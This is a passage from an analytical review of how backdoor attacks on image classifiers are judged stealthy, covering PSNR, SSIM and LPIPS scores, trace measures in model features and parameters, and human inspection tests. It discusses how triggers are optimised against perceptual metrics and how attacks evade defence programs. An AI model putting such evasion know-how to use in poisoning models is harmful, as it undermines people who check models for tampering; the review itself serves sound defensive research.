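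LPIPS can also exceed the threshold when people would hardly see a difference. Ghazanfari and colleagues used software to find changes that raise LPIPS as much as possible while moving no pixel value by more than 0.05, on a scale from 0 to 1. Nearly all the pictures in their test set went above 0.5, although they describe a change of this size as nearly imperceptible to people. Abad and colleagues cite the Ghazanfari paper for the threshold, but it was written partly to show this problem.

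Another reason for caution about the alternative triggers is that their LPIPS of about 0.127 on CIFAR-10 comes with an SSIM of only about 0.25. This SSIM is strangely low for a change of at most 8/255, since random noise of that size gives 0.48 even in a flat window. Both scores also barely change when the limit rises fourfold to 32/255. The software may have compared rescaled pixel values or applied SSIM with the wrong value range, but the paper gives too few details to tell. The combination of a low LPIPS and a very low SSIM should have been checked before anyone called the triggers stealthy.

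### Training against the measure

INACTIVE, the 2025 attack in Lin and colleagues' list, includes the measures in its training objective. Zhang, Wang and colleagues describe it in *Invisible Backdoor Attack against Self-supervised Learning*. (This Zhang is not the one who introduced LPIPS.) Self-supervised learning trains an encoder, a network that turns pictures into lists of features, on unlabeled pictures. Other people can then build classifiers on top of the encoder. INACTIVE puts the backdoor in the encoder and uses a second network to produce the triggered images.

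That second network is trained to achieve a high PSNR, a high SSIM and a low LPIPS, as well as to make the backdoor work. Zhang, Wang and colleagues then report the same three metrics as evidence of stealth. They describe the noise as "hardly detectable" but name no threshold.

*Invisible Backdoor Attack against Self-supervised Learning* reports widely different average PSNRs for the same attack. The introduction gives an SSIM of 0.9763 and a PSNR of 41.07 dB, averaged over six combinations of training and test datasets. For the three combinations where the encoder was trained on CIFAR-10, the averages are 0.9633 and 35.86 dB. In the supplement, which tests four other self-supervised training methods, they are 0.95 and 28.42 dB. SSIM differs little across these results, but the typical pixel change rises from 2.3 levels at 41.07 dB to 9.7 at 28.42 dB.

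Optimising a trigger for a good score makes the score weaker evidence of what a person would see. A PSNR of 28 dB corresponds to the same mean squared error however the attacker reached it, but inferring visibility from the score relies on the measure's past agreement with people's judgements. Those judgements were mostly of compression, blur, random noise and other distortions that nobody had designed to score well. Training software, by contrast, tries a great many changes and keeps those that combine a good score with a strong effect on the model. If the measure underrates some visible kind of change, the software may well find it, even if the attacker never knew about it.

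Ghazanfari and colleagues show that small, deliberate changes to images can easily make LPIPS less accurate. They used the human-judged triplets of crops that Zhang, Isola and colleagues had collected. On crops distorted by neural networks, LPIPS had agreed with people 83.5% of the time. After software altered one crop in each triplet by at most 8/255 per value, agreement fell to 68.4%. Ghazanfari and colleagues didn't ask people to judge the altered crops, but changes this small should rarely reverse a choice. The software could lower agreement in some triplets by raising the distance of the crop that people preferred, and in others by lowering the distance of the crop they rejected. An attacker would want the second effect, because it lowers a picture's score without making the picture look any better.

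How well a score supports a claim of invisibility depends on the measure and the value. A given PSNR limits the total error, so an attacker can't make a large change and still score well. INACTIVE's best average for one combination of datasets is 46.58 dB. On a 32×32 picture, that score allows a single pixel to change by 38 levels in all three colours if nothing else changes, and few viewers would be likely to notice. Its worst is 24.08 dB, which would allow a 3×3 square to change by 170 levels. INACTIVE doesn't make such squares, but they show how little a PSNR of 24 dB rules out.

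Optimising several measures together makes it harder to exploit any one of them. Measures left out of the objective provide even better evidence, and Zhang, Wang and colleagues report two, FID and FSIM, the second of which compares edges and other local features. INACTIVE scores well on both, but FSIM is closely related to SSIM and may miss the same differences. Zhang, Wang and colleagues also showed images to five people, and they concede that viewers can still detect subtle flaws such as slight colour changes.

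### One trigger, six sets of scores

Readers often compare a new attack's scores with those of an older attack in another paper. *WaNet*, the image-warping attack, provides a test of whether this works, because many papers have measured it on CIFAR-10 as a competitor to their own method. These include *Poison Ink* (2021), *SATBA* (2023) and *An Invisible Backdoor Attack Based On Semantic Feature* (2024). The 2024 paper is another of the three behind Lin and colleagues' PSNR range.

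| Who measured *WaNet* on CIFAR-10 | PSNR (dB) | SSIM | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Poison Ink* | 32.15 | 0.982 | 0.0042 |
| Tajalli and colleagues | 31.5 | 0.978 | 0.0043 |
| *An Invisible Backdoor Attack Based On Semantic Feature* | 29.60 | 0.975 | 0.0261 |
| *SATBA* | 29.24 | 0.951 | 0.0077 |
| Abad and colleagues | not given | 0.943 | 0.007 |
| *Invisible Backdoor Attack against Self-supervised Learning* | 14.94 | 0.773 | 0.0400 |

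Four of the five PSNRs are within 3 dB of one another, so their mean squared errors differ by at most a factor of two. The fifth is 17 dB below the highest, which makes its mean squared error more than 50 times as large. LPIPS varies almost tenfold. None of these papers is necessarily wrong, since several choices that papers often leave unstated can change the scores.

The scores depend most obviously on the attack settings. *WaNet* has adjustable settings for the spacing and strength of the warp, and a stronger warp moves pixels further. The attack's success rate also matters, because a faint trigger that usually fails shouldn't count as better disguised than a stronger one that works. The version of WaNet tested in *Poison Ink* has the best scores in the table, but its attack success rate is only 26% after training that included image transformations, which tend to weaken the trigger. Abad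 and colleagues report 60% for one of their models.

Pixel scale can produce the largest errors. PSNR is independent of the scale only if MAX matches it. Before training, software commonly standardises the pixels by subtracting the average and dividing by the standard deviation, which is roughly a quarter of the full range. If a researcher measures the error on these values and leaves MAX at 1, the squared error grows about sixteenfold and the PSNR drops by 12 dB. This mistake could explain much of the gap to 14.94 dB, but so could a stronger warp, and the published figures aren't enough to tell which it was.

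Resolution can matter even for CIFAR-10, whose pictures are all 32 by 32 pixels, because researchers sometimes enlarge them to suit a network built for bigger images. Zhang, Wang and colleagues enlarged them to 224 by 224 in one experiment. SSIM's window then covers a much smaller part of the scene, and the LPIPS network responds to smoother edges. Scores from different datasets also depend on the pictures themselves. *SATBA* gives *WaNet* a PSNR of 23.5 dB on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and 32.4 dB on a set of traffic signs.

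LPIPS also depends on the network used to compute it, because AlexNet and VGG have different features and weights. Abad and colleagues state that they used AlexNet. *An Invisible Backdoor Attack Based On Semantic Feature* reports an LPIPS value for the warp more than three times the one in *SATBA*, although its PSNR and SSIM are slightly better. The gap seems more likely to come from how the two papers computed LPIPS than from a difference in the warp.

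SSIM software may convert the pictures to luminance first, or it may compute a score for each colour channel and average the three. This choice probably makes only a modest difference for *WaNet*, because a warp shifts brightness and colour edges together. It probably matters more for a trigger that changes only hue.

The score can also depend on whether a program measures the altered picture before or after rounding its values to the 256 levels of an ordinary image file. Rounding adds an average squared error of about 1/12 on the 256-level scale, which at 31.5 dB changes the PSNR by less than 0.01 dB, too little to explain anything in the table. It matters for extremely faint triggers, because a change of less than half a level disappears when the file is saved, so a score computed before rounding includes a change that the saved file doesn't contain.

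Finally, the order of averaging affects PSNR. *Efficient Backdoor Attacks for Deep Neural Networks in Real-world Scenarios* (2023) describes a common procedure, which is to compute a PSNR for each picture and then average the results. For two pictures at 20 dB and 40 dB, this gives 30 dB. Averaging their squared errors first and then converting to PSNR gives 23 dB, because the 20 dB picture has a much larger squared error. *SATBA* reports a mean squared error of 90.2 for *WaNet* on CIFAR-10, which converts to 28.6 dB, but it states a PSNR of 29.24 dB. Averaging picture by picture would explain the difference. On the traffic signs, the converted value is 29.2 dB and the stated one is 32.4 dB.

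Averaging PSNR picture by picture never gives a lower result than converting the average mean squared error to PSNR, so readers can check published tables. For *WaNet* on ImageNet, *An Invisible Backdoor Attack Based On Semantic Feature* lists a mean squared error of 75.81, which converts to 29.3 dB, beside a PSNR of 28.01 dB. Because the listed PSNR is lower than the converted one, the two numbers can't describe the same pictures on the same scale.

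Either kind of average can hide the most visible triggers. INACTIVE's headline average of 41.07 dB includes a combination of datasets that averages 24.08 dB, and individual pictures in that combination may score even lower. If a single obvious trigger is enough to make someone suspicious, the lowest scores are more informative than the mean, and a paper could report them with almost no extra work.

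### What the scores are good for

Researchers have sensible reasons to report the scores despite these problems. A computer can calculate PSNR and SSIM for thousands of pictures in seconds, whereas a test on people requires recruiting, carefully instructing and paying them. Another researcher with the same images and code will get the same numbers. Some results are also similar across papers. *Poison Ink* reports a PSNR of 41.10 dB for FTrojan on CIFAR-10, and *Exploring Dynamic Properties of Backdoor Training Through Information Bottleneck* also reports a value above 40 dB.

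PSNR and SSIM can detect gross distortion. When Zhang, Wang and colleagues removed the stealth terms from INACTIVE's objective, the PSNR on CIFAR-10 fell from 41.80 to 5.65 dB and the SSIM from 0.99 to 0.10. A PSNR of 5.65 dB corresponds to a root-mean-square error of about 133 levels out of 255, which is obviously visible without a viewer study.

These numbers are most useful for comparing different strengths of one kind of change, measured by one team on the same pictures. As Lin and colleagues raised p from 26 to 34 dB, PSNR, SSIM and LPIPS all improved at every step, as we would expect when the same type of noise gets fainter. An attacker who wants the faintest of these triggers, or a defender who wants to test a detector on progressively harder ones, can rely on that order. The size of each step is harder to interpret. Raising p from 28 to 30 increases SSIM by 0.11, while raising it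 from 30 to 32 adds only 0.002. It would take a test on people to show whether the first step makes a correspondingly larger difference to a viewer.

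## Do the measures agree with one another and with traces inside the model?

PSNR, SSIM and LPIPS can sensibly rank different strengths of one trigger. Comparing different kinds of trigger is harder, because one measure may give better scores to small patches and another to faint noise. A backdoor also changes the model, and some authors call an attack stealthy because it leaves few traces there. Tajalli and colleagues tested whether image measures and model measures rank attacks in the same order.

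One paper calls every measurable trace of a backdoor a footprint. It distinguishes footprints from the ideal of being hard to tell from a clean system, which nobody can measure because no list of checks is ever complete. It looks for footprints in the image, the model's features and the model's parameters. Features are the numbers a network computes for a particular image just before it chooses a label. Parameters are the weights the network learned in training, which stay the same for every image.

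### Ten attacks in 76 configurations

Four of the ten attacks are familiar: BadNets, the blended attack of Chen and colleagues (Blend), WaNet and BppAttack. Adap-Patch and Adap-Blend also use patches and a blended picture, respectively, but they are designed to keep poisoned images from standing out in the features. Narcissus and Grond are clean-label attacks with optimised noise patterns, and Grond also spreads the backdoor thinly over the parameters. DFST uses a style filter as its trigger. DFBA needs no poisoned images because the attacker edits the weights of a trained model so that it responds to a small patch.

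Tajalli and colleagues ran the attacks on four datasets: CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 (32 pixels wide), Tiny-ImageNet (64 pixels), and Imagenette, ten classes of ImageNet photographs that they shrank to 80 pixels. The main comparison used ResNet18, a common convolutional network. They tried nine of the attacks at two poisoning rates per dataset, usually 5% and 0.3% of the training images, for 72 configurations. DFBA adds one configuration per dataset, bringing the total to 76.

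The image measures were L1, L2, L-infinity, MSE, PSNR, SSIM, LPIPS and three less common ones. One compares compact fingerprints of the two pictures, another measures the angle between their colour values, and the third compares a standard classifier's responses to them.

### How to measure a trace inside a model

If a model represents poisoned images as a distinct group, their features form a separate cluster. The silhouette score measures how well separated the poisoned and clean images are. For each image, let a be the average distance from its features to those of the other images in its own group (poisoned or clean), and b the average distance to those in the other group. The image's score is (b − a) / max(a, b), and these scores are averaged over all images. An average near 1 means the two clusters are well separated, and one near 0 means they overlap.

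The silhouette score can mislead when poisoned images split into several clusters. WaNet's do, according to the class each picture originally came from. Tajalli and colleagues therefore introduced the class-specific Davies–Bouldin index, or CDBI, which compares each of these subgroups with the clean images of the attacker's class:

CDBI = average over subgroups of (spread of clean images + spread of subgroup) / distance between their centres

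Spread is the average distance from a group's centre. A high CDBI means that the groups overlap, so the footprint is small.

Their remaining feature measure, the discriminant sliced-Wasserstein distance (DSWD), needs no clusters. The software projects the features of clean and triggered images onto lines along which the model tells classes apart. It then calculates how far one group's values would have to move along each line to match the other's. Attackers can optimize for such distances during training, just as they can for PSNR. *Understanding Impacts of Task Similarity on Backdoor Attack and Detection* (2022) describes an attack that minimizes a sliced-Wasserstein distance between the features of triggered and clean inputs.

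Two of the parameter measures come from Zheng, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *Data-free Backdoor Removal based on Channel Lipschitzness*. Trigger-activated change, or TAC, is the average change in a channel's output when the trigger is added to the input:

TAC = average over pictures of ‖F(x) − F(T(x))‖

UCLC, the upper bound on the channel Lipschitz constant, caps how much a channel can amplify any change in the input, whether or not the change is a trigger. It is the product of the length of the channel's weight vector and the largest stretch factor of each earlier layer. If two earlier layers can stretch a change by at most 2 and 3, and the channel's weight vector has length 1.5, the bound is 9. An input change with an L2 size of 0.1 can then move the channel's output by at most 0.9. UCLC can be computed from the weights alone, whereas TAC requires the trigger, which a defender normally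 doesn't have.

A channel can react to the trigger but have little influence on the answer, or it can amplify everything without reacting to the trigger in particular. Tajalli and colleagues combine measures of both properties in the TAC–UCLC product (TUP). For each channel, they divide its TAC in the backdoored model by its TAC in a clean model, then multiply by UCLC.

### Why L-infinity goes its own way

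These measures have different units, so Tajalli and colleagues compared only the orders in which they rank the configurations. Spearman's rank correlation, ρ, is 1 if two measures give the same order, −1 if one order is the reverse of the other, and around 0 if they are unrelated. For n items without ties,

ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of squared rank differences) / (n(n² − 1))

Before comparing the rankings, they turned every measure round where necessary so that a larger value meant a larger footprint. Three attacks on CIFAR-10 show how image measures can disagree:

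| | L1 | L2 | L-infinity | PSNR (dB) | SSIM | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 13.2 | 2.84 | 0.811 | 25.8 | 0.956 | 0.0044 |
| Blend | 230 | 4.92 | 0.191 | 21.0 | 0.784 | 0.0483 |
| WaNet | 46.5 | 1.42 | 0.173 | 31.5 | 0.978 | 0.0043 |

BadNets has the smallest L1 because it changes few values. But its largest change per image averages 207 levels out of 255, which gives it by far the largest L-infinity. Blend changes values across the whole image, by 19 levels on average and about 49 at most, so it has the worst score on every measure except L-infinity.

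From smallest to largest, the order is BadNets, WaNet, Blend for L1 and WaNet, Blend, BadNets for L-infinity. The squared rank differences are 4, 1 and 1, so Spearman's ρ = 1 − 36/24 = −0.5. L2 and PSNR rank the three attacks identically, so their ρ is 1. Attacks with nearly equal scores can still get different ranks. WaNet ranks ahead of BadNets on LPIPS, with scores of 0.0043 and 0.0044.

### Agreement across all the attacks

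Tajalli and colleagues calculated ρ for every pair of measures and averaged the results by type. They did this separately within each dataset and also for all 76 configurations pooled:

| Measures compared | Within each dataset | All pooled | 95% interval, pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image with image | +0.69 | +0.66 | 0.43 to 0.80 |
| Feature with feature | +0.61 | +0.57 | 0.42 to 0.65 |
| Parameter with parameter | +0.50 | +0.27 | −0.04 to 0.52 |
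| Image with feature | −0.09 | −0.11 | −0.41 to 0.24 |
| Image with parameter | −0.28 | −0.24 | −0.41 to 0.07 |
| Feature with parameter | +0.42 | +0.35 | 0.20 to 0.49 |

The image measures agree fairly well, but +0.69 overstates their independent agreement because L2, MSE and PSNR are practically the same measure counted three times. When Tajalli and colleagues left out PSNR, CDBI and TUP, which they derive from other measures in the set, average agreement was still higher within a type than across types, but the gap shrank from 0.50 to 0.35, with an interval from 0.09 to 0.52.

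Image scores barely correlate with how well a backdoor is hidden in the model's features (−0.09), and their correlation with how well it is hidden in the parameters is weakly negative (−0.28). A high PSNR is therefore not evidence that the backdoor is well hidden in the model.

Whether a less visible trigger actually causes a larger trace inside the model is a harder question. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space*, conjecture that it does, because a trigger that changes fewer pixels must rely on more influential features to succeed. The average footprints of the ten attacks fit this idea. Tajalli and colleagues express them as percentiles, where 0 is the smallest footprint in a dataset and 1 the largest:

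| Attack | Image | Features | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| BppAttack | 0.15 | 0.67 | 0.70 |
| DFBA | 0.27 | 1.00 | 0.91 |
| WaNet | 0.31 | 0.56 | 0.69 |
| BadNets | 0.37 | 0.70 | 0.69 |
| Grond | 0.42 | 0.33 | 0.19 |
| Adap-Patch | 0.57 | 0.23 | 0.52 |
| Blend | 0.62 | 0.59 | 0.45 |
| Adap-Blend | 0.69 | 0.34 | 0.40 |
| DFST | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.52 |
| Narcissus | 0.89 | 0.37 | 0.38 |

No attack has the smallest footprint in more than one column. The image and parameter columns have a rank correlation of about −0.75, much stronger than the −0.28 for single measures, probably because averaging several measures reduces noise. But the correlation comes from only ten attacks, whose inventors had different aims. Grond has the smallest parameter footprint because Xu and colleagues, two of whom also worked on the Tajalli study, designed it to keep that footprint small.

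The intervals in the earlier table are also a reason for caution. Configurations of the same attack share a trigger, so Tajalli and colleagues resampled whole attacks instead of treating the 76 results as independent. The interval for image and parameter measures then includes zero. L1 and TUP are the most clearly opposed, with an interval from −0.80 to −0.47, but this may be partly due to how TUP is defined. A trigger that changes many pixels also moves the channels of a clean model. TUP divides by that movement so that large triggers don't automatically get a large TUP, but the division could overcorrect if the backdoored model's response levels off as triggers grow.

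Some of the disagreement is noise. Tajalli and colleagues retrained four of the attacks with different random seeds, which change details such as the starting weights. TUP ranked the four in the same order every time, but UCLC's order from one seed had almost no relation to its order from another, so UCLC can't correlate strongly with anything else.

UCLC and TAC agree only weakly in the Tajalli study (+0.05 when pooled), although Zheng and colleagues had reported a strong correlation between them. The two results are compatible because a measure can be good at finding the suspicious channel in one model but poor at ranking different attacks. Zheng and colleagues compared the channels within a single BadNets model and found that those most sensitive to the trigger usually had a high UCLC, while Tajalli and colleagues compared whole models by their highest values.

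### A second study with a different measure of the model

*Exploring Dynamic Properties of Backdoor Training Through Information Bottleneck* also compares image scores with a model-level score, but follows the model throughout training. Its score uses mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another:

I(X; T) = sum over all pairs of p(x, t) × log[p(x, t) / (p(x)p(t))]

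X is the input picture and T is the output of the network's last hidden layer. The mutual information I(X; T) measures how much information about the picture the network retains, and it is 0 if X and T are independent. I(T; Y) measures how much information T contains about the network's prediction Y.

At several points in training, the researchers estimate both quantities for the attacker's class and for the other classes. Within the attacker's class, they make separate estimates for the clean images, the poisoned images and a mixture. The stealth score is the average absolute difference between the attacker's class and the mean of the other classes, after rescaling. A low score means that the attacker's class develops much like the others.

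The researchers report no positive correlation between the stealth score and LPIPS, PSNR or SSIM. With 10% poisoning on CIFAR-10, BadNets has the best stealth score, 0.282, followed by WaNet (0.400), Blend (0.444) and Adap-Blend (0.474). FTrojan, which hides its trigger in the image's frequency components, has the worst score, 0.550, despite a PSNR above 40 dB.

This is consistent with the Tajalli result, but the evidence is weaker. The text gives no correlation coefficient, and the comparison covers at most six attacks. The result also depends heavily on BadNets being the most visible of them. In the Tajalli measurements, Blend has worse PSNR, SSIM and LPIPS than BadNets, so a different choice of patch or blending strength could change the result.

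The stealth score has several limits. In an ordinary network without randomness, I(X; T) is constant whatever the network learns, so the researchers had to train versions of ResNet-18 and VGG16, another convolutional network, with random noise added to their internal outputs. They also had to know which images were poisoned. The score also depends on the poisoning rate. For example, BadNets scores 0.282 at 10% and 0.480 at 1%. The label-consistent attack scores 0.465, slightly better than BadNets at 1%, but it was measured at a different poisoning rate.

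The two studies also disagree about BadNets. The information-bottleneck researchers describe it as well integrated into the model, while Tajalli and colleagues find its feature and parameter footprints among the larger ones. Both can be right, because the stealth score compares amounts of information and gives little indication of where the poisoned images lie. In the information-bottleneck study's plots, the BadNets images still form a separate cluster. "Stealthy inside the model", like "invisible", can therefore mean different things depending on the measure.

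### Training images and test images

Chen and colleagues blended glasses faintly into the training faces and later used them at full strength. Mixing a pattern k into a picture x in the proportion α gives αk + (1 − α)x, so the change to the picture is α(k − x). Raising α from 0.2 in training to 1 in use made every pixel change five times as large, which lowers PSNR by 14 dB.

Three of the attacks in the Tajalli study have the same asymmetry on CIFAR-10:

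| | PSNR, poisoned images (dB) | PSNR, triggered images (dB) |
|---|---|---|
| Adap-Patch | 28.7 | 18.2 |
| Adap-Blend | 26.4 | 20.9 |
| Narcissus | 24.2 | 14.9 |

For Adap-Patch, the typical pixel change rises from about 9 levels in the training images to 31 in the test images. Adap-Patch therefore looks less visible than BadNets (PSNR 25.8 dB) if a paper reports the training images, and more visible if it reports the test images. SSIM hardly reflects this change, falling only from 0.972 to 0.956.

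The relevant score depends on whether the claim is about the training data or the finished system. A score measured on training images does not support a claim that nobody would notice the trigger in use, because that claim is about the images given to the finished system.

### A small patch on a bigger picture

DFBA's trigger has the same size in every dataset. Its L1 distance is 13.5 on both CIFAR-10 and Imagenette, but its PSNR rises from 25.3 dB on CIFAR-10 to 33.1 dB on Imagenette. Imagenette's images have 6.25 times as many pixels, which should add 8.0 dB, so image size explains nearly all of the 7.8 dB increase.

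The BadNets patch, by contrast, grew with the image. Its L1 rises from 13.2 to 73.3, and its PSNR stays at about 26 dB. DFBA's PSNR is therefore slightly lower than that of BadNets on CIFAR-10 and 7 dB higher on Imagenette, although neither attack's technique has improved. Adap-Patch shows both patterns. Its test trigger has nearly the same L1 on Tiny-ImageNet as on CIFAR-10, and its PSNR is almost 6 dB higher, but on Imagenette the L1 is much larger and the PSNR falls back to 18.4 dB. Unless a paper states both the trigger size and the image size, readers can't tell whether a better score reflects a different attack or just more untouched background.

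### When a small footprint means a failed backdoor

If a model never learns to respond to the trigger, there is little for a feature or parameter measure to detect. For BppAttack on Imagenette, a 5% poisoning rate gives an attack success rate of 73.6%, a DSWD of 1.34 and a TAC of 59.2. At 0.3%, the attack success rate is only 1.02%, so the backdoor practically doesn't exist. DSWD falls to 0.040 and TAC to 0.394, but these lower scores don't show that the attack has become stealthier. The PSNR is 40.6 dB at both rates because it depends on the trigger, not on whether the model learned it.

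The same thing happened when Tajalli and colleagues switched to a different kind of network, the transformer ViT-Small. BppAttack's success rate on CIFAR-10 fell to 3.5% and its DSWD to 0.022. Failed attacks like this are one reason the feature footprint ranking on ViT-Small matched the ResNet18 ranking less closely than the VGG16 ranking did.

Tajalli and colleagues repeated their analysis without the weak backdoors to check whether failed attacks had produced their main results. Requiring a success rate of at least 60% removed 15 of the 76 configurations, and requiring 80% removed 25. BppAttack still had the smallest image footprint, Adap-Patch the smallest feature footprint and Grond the smallest parameter footprint. With the 60% limit, the pooled negative correlation between image and parameter measures strengthened slightly from −0.24 to −0.32, so failed attacks had not caused it. They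 may have caused part of the agreement between feature and parameter measures, whose correlation fell from +0.35 to +0.29.

Only one configuration each of Adap-Patch and Grond met the 80% limit, so each attack's ranking rested on a single trained model. Tajalli and colleagues trained 14 more models for each attack on CIFAR-10 and compared them with 28 models from four other attacks. All 15 Grond models and 13 of the 15 Adap-Patch models reached 80% success. On the silhouette score and CDBI, every Adap-Patch model had a smaller footprint than all 28 models from the other attacks. The same was true of every Grond model on UCLC and TUP. But the ranges overlapped on DSWD and TAC, so the result depends partly on the choice of measure.

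Attacks with small footprints in the features and parameters tended to have lower success rates. The model with the smallest feature footprint, which was attacked with Adap-Patch, had a success rate of only 41.6%. Tajalli and colleagues found almost no such trade-off for changes to the image, since BppAttack and DFBA combine the smallest changes with success rates close to 100%. But these two attacks require more access, because the attacker controls the training in BppAttack and edits the model in DFBA. The trade-off can still appear within a single attack. When Lin and colleagues raised the PSNR of their triggers to 32 and 34 dB, the attack success rate fell.

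### What Tajalli and colleagues ask papers to report

They recommend reporting the attack success rate beside every footprint, along with the accuracy on clean images, the poisoning rate and what the attacker controls. In their view, researchers who claim an attack is stealthy should say where they looked for traces, and should support a broad claim with at least one measure each for the image, the features and the parameters. For the image, they recommend both a pixel-based score and a perceptual one such as LPIPS. They advise against combining the measures into a single stealth score, partly because attackers could optimise for it.

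They also do not treat evading a defence program as proof of stealth. They ran ten such programs and found that each tended to respond to the kind of trace it was built to detect, so an attack that evades one may still be easily detected by another.

The study had no human participants, so it did not measure how often a viewer would notice a trigger. Its authors call the image measures imperfect proxies for human perception. BppAttack ranks first in the image column because its trigger changes the pictures least, by the average of ten formulas.

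## What do the inspection tests in attack papers show?

Some attack papers test their images on people, usually a few dozen, and report a fooling rate, which is the share of wrong answers. Nguyen and Tran measured 28% for *WaNet* in 2021, in a test that later attack papers used as a model. Xiang, Zhao and colleagues measured 80% for InvLBA in *Invisible Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks for Generative Data Augmentation* (2026). The two rates aren't directly comparable, because people who guess blindly get 50% wrong in the first test and 80% in the second.

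### Three tasks and the score for guessing

In the simplest task, viewers see one image at a time and say whether it is altered. When half the images are altered, someone who guesses gets 50% wrong, however often they answer "altered". For example, someone who flags 70% of the images at random misses 30% of the altered ones and wrongly flags 70% of the others, for an average error rate of 50%. But if only one image in ten is altered, a viewer who never flags anything is wrong 10% of the time.

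Other researchers show viewers an original next to its altered copy and ask which is which, so a guesser is again wrong 50% of the time. Xiang and colleagues asked viewers to find the one altered image among five, so a guesser is wrong 80% of the time.

### Eyesight and readiness to flag

Viewers judging single images can miss an altered image, which lowers the detection rate (the share of altered images they flag), or flag an unaltered one, which raises the false alarm rate. A suspicious viewer misses fewer altered images and flags more unaltered ones, without being any better at telling them apart.

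Signal detection theory, the standard method for analysing such answers, separates the two. It assumes that each image gives the viewer some impression of oddness, which varies from image to image along a bell curve. Altered images have the same curve, shifted upwards, and the viewer flags whatever passes a personal threshold. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the curves in standard deviations:

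d′ = z(detection rate) − z(false alarm rate)

The function z turns a proportion into a position on the bell curve, so z(0.5) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1. A d′ of 0 means the viewer can't tell the two kinds of image apart.

Suppose three people each judge 50 altered and 50 unaltered images:

| Viewer | Altered images flagged | Unaltered images flagged | Altered images missed | All answers wrong | d′ |
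|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suspicious | 49 of 50 | 25 of 50 | 2% | 26% | 2.1 |
| Balanced | 42 of 50 | 8 of 50 | 16% | 16% | 2.0 |
| Cautious | 25 of 50 | 1 of 50 | 50% | 26% | 2.1 |

All three viewers can tell altered images from unaltered ones about equally well. The cautious viewer misses half the altered images but flags fewer unaltered ones than a guesser with the same miss rate, who would flag half of them.

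### What WaNet's 28% means

Nguyen and Tran drew 25 random pictures from GTSRB, a collection of German traffic-sign photographs, made an altered copy of each and mixed the copies with the originals. They trained 40 people on how the attack works and what its images look like, then asked them to judge whether each of the 50 pictures had been altered. They did this for five attacks, collecting 2,000 answers for each. The last column below converts the published percentages to d′.

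| Attack | Altered images missed | False alarms | All answers wrong | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 8.7% | 6.1% | 7.4% | 2.9 |
| Blended picture | 1.4% | 10.1% | 5.7% | 3.5 |
| Stripes | 2.7% | 2.6% | 2.6% | 3.9 |
| Simulated reflection | 2.3% | 13.1% | 7.7% | 3.1 |
| WaNet | 38.6% | 17.4% | 28.0% | 1.2 |

These viewers were clearly better than chance at spotting altered images. They flagged 61.4% of the altered images but only 17.4% of the unaltered ones, which gives a d′ of 1.23 (z(0.614) = 0.29 and z(0.174) = −0.94). Nguyen and Tran call the 38.6% of altered images that the viewers missed "not far away" from the 50% that random selection would give, but someone who missed 38.6% by guessing would also have flagged 61.4% of the unaltered images.

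The fooling rate is 22 percentage points below chance, a gap too large for the size of the test to explain. Even if each person's 50 answers were no more informative than one, the standard error of the average over 40 people would be at most √(0.28 × 0.72 / 40), or about 7 points.

The claim in *WaNet* that people can't detect the images is therefore wrong for this test. The results do support the weaker claim that the warp is much harder to spot than the four older triggers. Nguyen and Tran also show what gave some images away. One round sign was not quite round, and another sign's right edge curved slightly. A warp may be harder to hide in traffic signs because people know what shape they should be.

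Under the same theory, if these viewers always chose the image that looked oddest, their d′ of 1.23 means they would be wrong about 19% of the time with pairs and about 43% of the time when looking for one altered image among five. The same viewers would therefore produce fooling rates of 19%, 28% or 43%, depending on the task. Xiang and colleagues say that they follow the *WaNet* protocol, but they use groups of five, which puts their scores on a different scale.

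Two later papers tested WaNet again to compare it with their own attacks. *Versatile Backdoor Attack with Visible, Semantic, Sample-specific and Compatible Triggers* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) asked 40 people to judge ten altered and ten unaltered images for each attack. *Is It Possible to Backdoor Face Forgery Detection with Natural Triggers?* (Han, Yang and colleagues, 2024) showed faces to 22 people and reported the share of images they judged to be poisoned.

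| WaNet tested by | Altered images missed | False alarms | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nguyen and Tran | 38.6% | 17.4% | 1.2 |
| Wang and colleagues | 42.3% | 28.5% | 0.8 |
| Han and colleagues | 93.2% | 2.3% | 0.5 |

Viewers missed a far larger share of WaNet images in the third test, but this doesn't show that WaNet was better hidden, because they flagged hardly any images, altered or not. The last d′ is also very uncertain. Every percentage that Han and colleagues report is a multiple of 1/44, which suggests that each of the 22 people saw two images per attack. With so few answers, the 95% interval for d′ runs from about −0.5 to 1.5, so WaNet could have been invisible on faces or as easy to detect as on traffic signs.

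### Seeing a difference without knowing the original

*Poison Ink*, also from 2021, describes an attack that hides a colour along the edges of objects. The researchers took 50 clean images from ImageNet and CIFAR-10 and showed each one beside its altered copy. Thirty volunteers, aged 18 to 30 and all familiar with backdoor attacks, chose the image in each pair that they thought was clean.

| | PSNR, ImageNet (dB) | SSIM, ImageNet | LPIPS, ImageNet | Fooling rate, ImageNet | Fooling rate, CIFAR-10 |
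|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 27.03 | 0.9921 | 0.0149 | 0% | 0% |
| SPM | 38.65 | 0.9665 | 0.0022 | 38.3% | 16.7% |
| LSB | 51.14 | 0.9975 | 0.0003 | 51.7% | 43.3% |
| Poison Ink | 41.62 | 0.9915 | 0.0020 | 53.3% | 46.7% |

SPM adds a faint checkerboard to the whole picture, and LSB, the hidden-text trigger of Li and colleagues, changes only the lowest-order bits of the pixel values. Nobody mistook a BadNets picture for the clean one, although its SSIM is slightly better than Poison Ink's. SPM and Poison Ink have almost the same LPIPS on ImageNet, and both round to 0.0001 on CIFAR-10, but viewers found SPM's checkerboard much easier to identify than Poison Ink's trigger.

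A fooling rate near 50% in this task doesn't show that the two images look the same. Viewers had to decide which one was clean, and they could see a difference without knowing which image had been altered. If one copy of a photograph is slightly warmer in colour, for example, either could be the original. To test whether people see any difference, researchers would have to include pairs of identical images and ask "same or different?", as Zhang, Isola and colleagues did in one of their tests of LPIPS.

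The number of answers in *Poison Ink* is also unclear. The paper reports 1,500 per attack, from 30 people and 50 pairs, but all its non-zero fooling rates are multiples of 1/60, such as 23/60 for SPM and 32/60 for Poison Ink on ImageNet. With 1,500 answers, every count would have to be a multiple of 25, which is very unlikely to happen by chance. Perhaps each person judged only two pairs per attack and dataset, which would give 60 answers.

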